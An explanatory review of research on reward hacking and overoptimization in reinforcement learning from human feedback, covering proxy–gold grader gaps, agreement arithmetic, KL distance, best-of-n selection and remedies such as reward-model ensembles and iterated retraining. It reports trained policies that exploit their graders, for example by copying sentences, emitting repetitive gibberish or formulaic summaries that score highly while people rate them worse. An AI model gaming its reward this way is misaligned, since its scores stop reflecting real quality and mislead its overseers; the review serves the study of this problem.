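# Reported declines in agreement between training graders and expert judgment as reward rises

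## What is compared, and what counts as a decline

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, an automatic grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers want answers that a physician, a mathematician or a careful reader would call good, but they cannot pay such people to score every answer in a training run, so they use a cheaper automatic grader. After enough training, the grader's scores can keep rising while better judges see no further improvement, or see the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization.

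The evidence for a decline comes from grading the same answers twice. A researcher saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds and collects answers from each one. The training grader scores these answers, and so does a source that the researcher trusts more. The model being trained is called the policy, and the training grader's score is called the proxy reward. The other source's judgment is called the gold judgment, but "gold" means only that the researcher trusts it more than the proxy. In most of these studies the gold judgment comes from another program, and few have had domain experts grade successive checkpoints.

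### How a policy learns from a grader

One common grader is a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then trained the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can repeat these steps by collecting new comparisons on the new policy's summaries.

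The reward model learns from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person choosing between two answers with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ prefers the first with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and anyone comparing two reward models has to choose a zero point.

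For open-ended questions in medicine or science, many developers now use a rubric instead, meaning a checklist written for the particular prompt. A language model reads the answer and marks each criterion as passed or failed. The reward is the weighted share of criteria passed:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts, with criteria such as "exactly five artifacts", "each from a different culture and period" and "well organized". If these carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, a well-organized answer with five artifacts, two of them Roman, fails only the second criterion and earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud,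 Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which an answer earns the absolute weight of each fault it avoids. If the curator's rubric also included "wanders off topic" at −2, the same answer would earn 9 out of 12 if it stayed on topic.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) train with such a reward by sampling 16 answers to each prompt. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The update does not use the gold judgment. If the grader wrongly credits 4 of the 16 answers with meeting a criterion, whatever those four have in common becomes more likely in the next round.

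Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy rewards even on prompts it has never seen. Lambert writes that overfitting concerns one measure on two sets of data, while in overoptimization the measure no longer matches the goal.

### KL distance and best-of-n sampling

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing runs, since one run may change the policy more in a hundred steps than another does in a thousand. Many studies therefore report KL distance, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. Each answer the trained policy writes has one probability under that policy and another under the starting model. The KL distance is the average natural logarithm of the first divided by the second, measured in nats. At 2.3 nats, the policy's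 answers are about ten times as probable, in the geometric mean, as they were under the starting model. KL distance is not a true distance, because swapping the two models changes its value. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of it from the reward during training, partly to keep the policy from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model had seen.

A grader can also exert pressure without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and the one the grader scores highest is kept. A larger n means stronger selection, and the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 6 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used both methods and fitted curves to the gold score as a function of KL distance. They found that reinforcement learning needs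 far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare optimization pressure between the two methods.

### What has served as the gold judgment

The most direct choice is to ask people. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. The labelers were lay readers, which suits the task because anyone who has read a Reddit post can judge a summary of it. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. So when a paper reports agreement with human judgment, 100% is not a realistic benchmark.

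Judging medical and scientific answers calls for domain experts, whose time is expensive, so experts usually write the grading criteria and a language model applies them. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, works this way, with rubrics written by physicians. A gold score on HealthBench therefore measures how well an answer meets the physicians' criteria as interpreted by a model.

To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They had it label pairs of answers, then used those labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as training graders. The large model's score, called the gold score, is correct by definition, so every divergence from it is real within the experiment, but people might not diverge from a reward model in the same way.

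In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a test suite can settle correctness. Where neither exists, researchers often use stronger language models as reference judges. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much for the same amount of text and is affordable only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which they call a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Their panel uses the same rubric as the training grader, so any gap between the two must come from differences in how they apply it, and the comparison cannot reveal flaws in the rubric itself.

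### Falling scores, widening gaps and falling agreement

Papers report three different findings as a decline.

The plainest kind of decline is a fall in the gold score. The average gold score rises for a while, peaks, and then drops while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Judged by the gold score, the answers are now worse than those from an earlier checkpoint. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. In a medical run by Yang and colleagues, the gold score peaked near step 240 of 600 and then fell.

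A widening proxy–gold gap is a weaker finding than a falling gold score, because the gap can grow while the answers improve. The gap is the average proxy score minus the average gold score on the same answers, and Gao and colleagues read it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed around zero and equally variable. The average gold score is then 1 among answers with a proxy score of 2, and 2 among answers with a proxy score of 4. Selecting answers with the higher proxy score doubles the gap, but it also doubles the average gold score. Gao and colleagues use a version of this model to show that noise of this kind can never make the gold score fall. The gold score did fall in their experiments, so some other kind of error must have caused it.

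Agreement is the share of individual judgments on which the training grader and the gold judgment coincide. Computing it requires both verdicts on every item, so averages are not enough. With pass/fail criteria, researchers can simply count the matching verdicts. Reward models output real numbers, so researchers have to check instead whether two models rank a pair of answers the same way. The gap between two models' average scores also needs careful interpretation, because reward model scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, which makes the initial gap zero by construction.

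The choice among these measures also affects the reported onset, the point at which the gold and proxy scores begin to diverge. The proxy score may start rising faster than the gold score before the gold score peaks. A study that dates the onset to the gold peak can therefore place it later than a study of the same run that dates it to when the gap first widens.

### Counting the disagreements

For unweighted pass/fail criteria, simple arithmetic ties the gap to agreement. Each judgment falls into one of four cells: both graders pass the criterion, both fail it, only the training grader passes it (overclaim), or only the gold judgment passes it (underclaim). Write the shares as $a$, $b$, $o$ and $u$, which add up to 1. The proxy score is $a + o$ and the gold score is $a + u$. Subtracting gives

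$$\text{gap} = o - u, \qquad \text{disagreement} = o + u = \text{gap} + 2u.$$

Disagreement can therefore never be smaller than the gap. It exceeds the gap by twice the underclaim, because disagreement counts every error, while errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap.

Take 100 judgments on answers from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one, with invented numbers:

| | Early | Late |
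|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 35 | 42 |
| Both fail | 50 | 26 |
| Only the training grader passes (overclaim) | 10 | 30 |
| Only the gold judgment passes (underclaim) | 5 | 2 |
| Proxy score | 45 | 72 |
| Gold score | 40 | 44 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 5 | 28 |
| Agreement | 85% | 68% |

Agreement falls by 17 points and the gap grows by 23, yet the gold score rises from 40 to 44. The late answers are better, but by much less than the 27-point gain in the training grader's score. Someone who reads only that agreement "declined from 85% to 68%" could easily conclude, wrongly, that training had damaged the policy.

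The reverse inference, from diverging scores to falling agreement, works better. If the gold score falls while the proxy rises, the gap between them has to widen. If it widens by more than twice the initial underclaim, agreement has to fall, because underclaim cannot drop below zero to offset the rise in overclaim. The initial underclaim in the table is 5, so any widening beyond 10 points guarantees a fall in agreement. Below that threshold, the gap can grow while agreement stays the same. For example, if overclaim rises from 10 to 14 and underclaim falls from 5 to 1, the gap grows from 5 to 13 but agreement stays at 85%.

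Published counts fit the identities. Before any reinforcement learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of their panel on answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On medical prompts, overclaim was 10.3% and underclaim 6.8%, so the gap was only 3.5 points even though 17.1% of the verdicts were in dispute. Judged by average scores alone, GPT-4o-mini would have looked like a rather good grader. Yang and colleagues counted verdicts late in training, at step 600 of their medical run. The training grader passed 87.7% of criteria and the reference judge 48.7%, with overclaim at 41.5% and underclaim at 2.5%. The difference in pass rates and the difference between overclaim and underclaim are both 39.0 points. Agreement was 56%, and because underclaim had almost vanished, the gap accounted for nearly all of the disagreement.

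With weighted criteria, the same identities hold for shares of weight, but mixing weighted and unweighted shares can give results that look inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report one run in which the reward left out about half the criteria at random at each step. The average gap was 38.4 points and the overclaim was 37.2%. The gap could never exceed the overclaim if both used unweighted counts. Here the scores are weighted and the overclaim is a plain fraction of criteria, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

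### Why a biased judge is not enough

Yang and colleagues rely on the two curves moving apart as evidence of a decline, and they don't interpret the size of the gap between them. Every judge has some bias, so a lenient training grader or a harsh reference judge could produce a gap on its own. A constant bias shifts a whole curve up or down, so it can't make the curves move apart. For example, if the training grader always scores 10 points too high, this creates a 10-point gap at both the first and last checkpoints.

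A grader with fixed error rates, perhaps a more realistic kind of bias, does not produce the pattern either. Suppose it wrongly passes 30% of the criteria that an answer fails, and passes every criterion that the answer satisfies. When answers truly satisfy 40% of criteria, it passes 58%. When they satisfy 60%, it passes 72%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 12 as the policy improves, because there are fewer failed criteria to pass wrongly. In the invented table above, by contrast, the training grader passes 10 of the 60 criteria that the gold judgment fails at the early checkpoint, and 30 of 56 at the late one, so its rate of false passes rises from 17% to 54%. The rate rises because the answers have shifted towards the kind the grader gets wrong, while the grader itself has stayed the same.

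Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is incomplete because the reference judge's errors may also change with the policy. Training often makes answers longer and more uniform. If the reference judge marks such answers down more than an expert would, for example because it misses a point in a long list, the gold score would fall even though an expert might see no decline. No comparison between two automatic judges can rule this out. That requires an outside check, either by examining the criteria on which the judges disagree or by asking people.

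## Human labels on increasingly optimized summaries and answers

Some of the early work on automatic graders and human readers dealt with summaries. The experiments below date from 2017 to 2020, and their largest model had 6.7 billion parameters. They are old but still useful because people supplied the gold judgment.

### Training on word overlap

ROUGE metrics score a summary by how much of its wording also appears in a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent neural network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One version was trained only to predict the words of the human-written summaries. A second started from the first and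 was trained further with reinforcement learning, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third was trained on both objectives at once.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated summaries of 100 articles on two scales from 1 to 10. Five people rated each summary without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
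| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised the metric it trained on by 3.6 points but lowered the summaries' readability by 2.6 points and their relevance by 0.8. The larger drop in readability fits the way ROUGE works, since it gives credit for the right words even when they don't form sentences. In one example, about a Formula One race, the reinforcement-learning summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the word-prediction model's, although it ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

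The third version scored 1.4 points higher on ROUGE-L than the version trained on word prediction, and it got the best human ratings. Some optimization of this crude metric was therefore associated with better summaries, and optimizing it alone with worse ones. The study compared only three finished models, with no checkpoints in between, so it can't show where readability started to fall.

### Labels collected once, or throughout training

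ROUGE is a fixed formula, but a reward model trained on human choices can be retrained when the policy starts producing text unlike anything the labelers have seen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such retraining makes a difference. The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and labelers working through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. In the "offline" condition, people labeled only the starting model's outputs. In the "online" condition, they also labeled the current policy's outputs as training continued, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

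Online training made little difference for simple matters of style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied at 50% on continuing a story cheerfully and split 52–48 on continuing it with vivid physical detail. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the online policy's version on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit).

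This is weak evidence for continued labeling. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labels is expensive. Their comparisons were noisy enough that a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts.

The same experiment also went wrong because of the human judgments. The online policies learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, though they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. When the authors checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

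But the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. They suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy, and they had not instructed labelers to penalize it. Two authors picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, while labelers and authors agreed less than half the time. Comparing the reward model with these labelers would have revealed little wrong, because both favored copying. Human judgments used as the gold standard can share a flaw with the grader, especially when the grader learned from the same people.

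In a side experiment, Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, and used a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. The resulting policy's average score was equivalent to a 99.97% probability of "positive". All six of its samples in the appendix are the same gibberish, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly", regardless of the preceding story.

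### One reward model under increasing pressure

The following year Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, went back to collecting labels in large batches. They worked much more closely with the labelers, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Labelers also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. The share that each won stayed roughly constant over the project, so the labelers' standards probably didn't drift much.

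This let them test how far a policy could be optimized against a reward model before the model's scores became useless. They used a fixed reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, rm3, from the third of four generations they trained during the project. They trained separate policies against it, each with a different KL penalty. The smaller the penalty, the further a policy moves from its starting point and the higher the average reward it reaches.

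Small changes in the penalty coefficient can produce large changes in KL distance. Among the policies trained against rm3 that the appendix lists, a coefficient of 0.10 gave a KL distance of 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19.0. The experiment also included a policy at 250 nats. For a summary at the task's upper limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), 250 nats is about 5.2 per token. This means each token was roughly 180 times as probable as under the starting model, in the geometric mean. At 19 nats, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5.

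Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. If they chose the policy's summaries half the time, they favored neither overall. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference in reward between the two summaries to predict how often people will choose the policy's, so predicted and actual preference can be compared on the same scale.

Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their actual preference for the summaries fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that people liked the summaries less as the model's scores rose. The gold score, which fell, came from real people in this case.

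The size of the decline is harder to determine because Stiennon and colleagues published the result only as a curve. Their text and tables don't list the preference rates, the KL distance at the peak or the number of comparisons behind each point. Each point is also a separate policy trained with a different penalty, not a checkpoint from a single run, so the curve doesn't show when in training the decline began.

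The experiment used one small reward model and policies of the same size. The lay labelers mostly read posts about relationships, so it is unclear whether specialists judging technical answers would see the turn earlier, later or at all.

### What the reward model had seen

The appendix lists the source of every training label, which helps explain the failure. The entries for rm3 total about 47,000 comparisons. About 2,600 of them, or 5.5%, involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most heavily optimized summaries in the set were the best of 63 samples, at 3.2 nats. The reward model's training data therefore included no human labels on summaries from a policy at 19 nats, let alone 250.

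For the next reward model, rm4, the researchers added roughly 17,600 comparisons. About 12,000 of these included summaries from the three policies trained against rm3, which were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against rm4, ended up 18 nats from the supervised model, within the range the new labels covered. Labelers preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time.

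The new labels probably contributed to this, but successive reward models also had better training settings and cleaner data. The researchers did not repeat the full reinforcement-learning curve with rm4, so the later reward model may have only moved the turning point further out.

### Summaries from the far end of the curve

The appendix prints samples from an overoptimized policy. In one post, someone has left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement now spends the day watching Netflix. The policy's summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and never mentions Netflix. The other samples follow nearly the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does or postpones something, followed by three question marks, then something is "negatively" affected, and the summary ends with swearing and a plea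 such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

The researchers found biases matching some of these habits when they tested the final reward models. One test used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not normally ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries, which should make them worse. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave the altered version the higher score about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Over 60% of the Reddit posts came from two relationship forums, where a good summary often ends with a request for advice. The smaller model may have learned to reward the request itself, and a policy optimized strongly enough against that model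 would then add one to every summary.

In another test, people edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred it 87% of the time, compared with 89% for people. When the edit made it shorter, the figures were 64% for the model and 76% for people. So the model undervalued improvements that shortened the text, which fits the long-winded samples. These tests show that the biases existed in a model closely related to rm3. They don't show how much each bias contributed to the fall in human preference, since nobody retrained a policy with the biases removed.

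### Selection by ROUGE and by reward models

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, drawing up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. They graded the summaries with ROUGE, their two final reward models, and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about three quarters as much data.

Selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selection by any of the reward models, and human preference peaked at a substantially lower level with ROUGE. Both ROUGE and a learned reward model fail when optimized hard enough, but the learned model gave people better summaries before it failed. The ROUGE result connects this experiment with the one by Paulus and colleagues.

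The largest best-of-n selection here corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats from the supervised model, far below the highest values on the reinforcement-learning curve. At the same average reward, labelers found the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although the reinforcement-learning policy had moved further from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues later found the same difference in KL.

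### Agreement on individual pairs

The appendix reports average preferences and how often a labeler's choice between two summaries matched that of another labeler or an automatic grader. The summaries in each pair came from the same model, so that no grader could score well just by recognizing the better model.

| Agreement with a labeler | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B model after reinforcement learning |
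|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Between the second and third columns, the larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell by 7.4 points, while the labelers' agreement with one another fell by 10.4 points. The reward model still matched a labeler about as often as a second labeler did, so its drop in agreement doesn't by itself show that it had become worse at judging what people want. The most likely reason for the declines is that the trained policy's summaries had become more similar in quality, which made it harder to choose between them. The researchers' agreement with each other was also lowest, at about 65%, when they compared two summaries from a single reinforcement-learning policy.

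The labelers' 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points, so their decline could be much smaller or larger than it looks. ROUGE is easier to interpret, because its agreement fell to chance on pairs where the larger reward model still did clearly better. The last column covers the final policy, which people liked, rather than one of the overoptimized policies. Agreement was lower there without any sign that the summaries had become worse. A fall in agreement between a grader and experts therefore means little without knowing how well the experts agree with each other on the same answers.

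## Experiments in which a larger reward model plays the expert

Stiennon and colleagues drew their human-labeled curve for a single reward model. Each point requires many human comparisons, so few research teams could afford to draw a curve for every size of grader and amount of training data. Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a large reward model, which can score every policy's answers at little cost.

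### The design, step by step

The setting comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The policy is a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. The gold model is InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The experiment has four steps.

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt and the gold model scores both. The higher-scoring answer always counts as the preferred one, however narrow the margin. The researchers collect 100,000 of these comparisons and set 10% aside for testing.
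2. They train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the other 90,000. The training data record which answer won but not the gold scores. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two even smaller models barely beat chance, so the researchers dropped them.
3. They optimize the policy against one proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The gold model has no influence on this step.
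4. Both models score the resulting answers.

Afterwards the researchers scale the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also rescale each proxy's scores, which end up on the wrong scale because the labels show which response won but not by how much. This correction partly determines the size of the gap between proxy and gold scores, but it doesn't affect where the gold score peaks.

### Two curves and their peaks

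Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL distance. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows at a fairly steady rate. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

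The coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ measures how much gold score the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that gain shrinks.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their test of the reinforcement-learning formula was weaker, because they had already seen the complete runs when they chose its form. They fitted it to low KL distances and extrapolated from there. This formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very short runs. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

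The peak lies where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

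At that distance the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so the peak score is $R^* = \beta d^*$.

Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients without listing them, so the following values are invented. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score in reinforcement learning peaks at $d \approx 10.3$, a KL distance of about 106 nats, and reaches about 3.1. Small changes in $\beta$ move this peak a long way:

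| $\beta$ (with $\alpha = 1$) | Peak distance $d^*$ | KL distance at the peak | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 nats | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 nats | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 nats | 5.0 |

The formulas also give the curve the same shape relative to its peak for any coefficients. At $x$ times the peak distance, the gold score is $x(2-x)$ times its maximum for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ times its maximum for reinforcement learning. A run that stops at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the peak KL, has 75% of the possible gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. At twice the peak distance, best-of-n has lost the whole gain, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of it.

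The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that predicted it well. The gold score's growth slows from the start, so the proxy score begins to overstate the improvement long before the gold score peaks. Someone watching only the gold score would see nothing wrong until that peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to noise in the proxy, which wastes some of the optimization but can't reverse it. They think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The curves fit this account, but the experiment doesn't test it because it never separates the two kinds of error.

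### What moved the peak

Larger proxies diverged less from the gold reward model. With the policy and the 90,000 comparisons held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ fell as size increased. As the table shows, a modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much longer training before the gold score starts to fall.

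More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer hardly beat chance, whatever their size. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The gold score after optimization did not improve with the extra passes, but it improved substantially with the new data.

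The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both trained against a proxy of 12 million. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although a more capable policy might have found the proxy's weaknesses sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

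A KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At any given KL distance, policies trained with the penalty had the same gold scores as policies trained without it but higher proxy scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL distance. At first, reinforcement learning needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

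### Noisy labels and groups of reward models

Gao and colleagues used closed models and perfectly consistent labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public kit for simulating human feedback. In one condition, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

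They found the same trends with proxy size and data size. But with best-of-n, they had trouble seeing any overoptimization from clean labels, even when they sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or 8.4 nats, so they used the noisy labels to make it visible. Randomly reversing labels is a crude imitation of people, who disagree mostly about close pairs and may share biases that never show up as disagreement.

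The main purpose of the study was to test a remedy. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data and combined their scores $R_i$ in one of three ways: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(R_i - \bar{R})^2.$$

Suppose the five proxies give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and all give another answer 2.5. The mean favors the first answer, 3 to 2.5, because one proxy gave it a 6. The minimum favors the second, 2.5 to 2, and so does the third rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, 2.5 to 1.8.

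In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, combining the proxies' scores by taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement showed no overoptimization, with or without noisy labels. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold score over that of a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%).

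Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but did not prevent it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which prevented the decline but lowered the gold score considerably. The cautious rules with the small penalty avoided this loss, and in a longer run of 10,000 steps their gold score stayed close to its best level. A KL penalty can therefore help more when combined with a better grader than it did alone in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

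The spread of the five proxies' scores helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. Under the mean, the policy apparently drifted towards answers that some proxies overrated.

None of these rules can help when all five proxies make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues' proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data, so they could easily share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined this weakness in *Helping or Herding?* and concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

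Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported overoptimization with these methods as well, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

The KL distances in these studies are not all on the same scale. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues estimate the distance as half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This estimate is accurate when the policies are close but can be far off when they are not. A peak at, say, 100 nats in their plots may therefore not correspond to 100 nats in Gao and colleagues' plots.

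### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Since $\beta$ seems to come from answers unlike the proxy's training data, an obvious remedy is to retrain the proxy on the new policy's answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did with human labels. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this could help. They divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy, and assume that every round begins again at the start of the curve with the same coefficients. Each round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and all $k$ together give

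$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, splitting the distance of 10.3 into four rounds would raise the gold score from 3.1 to 7.4. If the formula held exactly, using $k$ rounds would put the peak $k$ times as far out and make it $k$ times as high, so more rounds would always help. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail at some point because the curve is unreliable at very short distances.

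*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reported a more modest result from four rounds of real retraining. The experiment used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies built on a 70-million-parameter model, and the same AlpacaFarm gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each round, the gold model labeled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps.

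In the first round, the gold score fell steeply beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and dropped below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL distances if the policy had restarted from the original model each time. The gap between the proxy and gold scores had also narrowed. But the improvements were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

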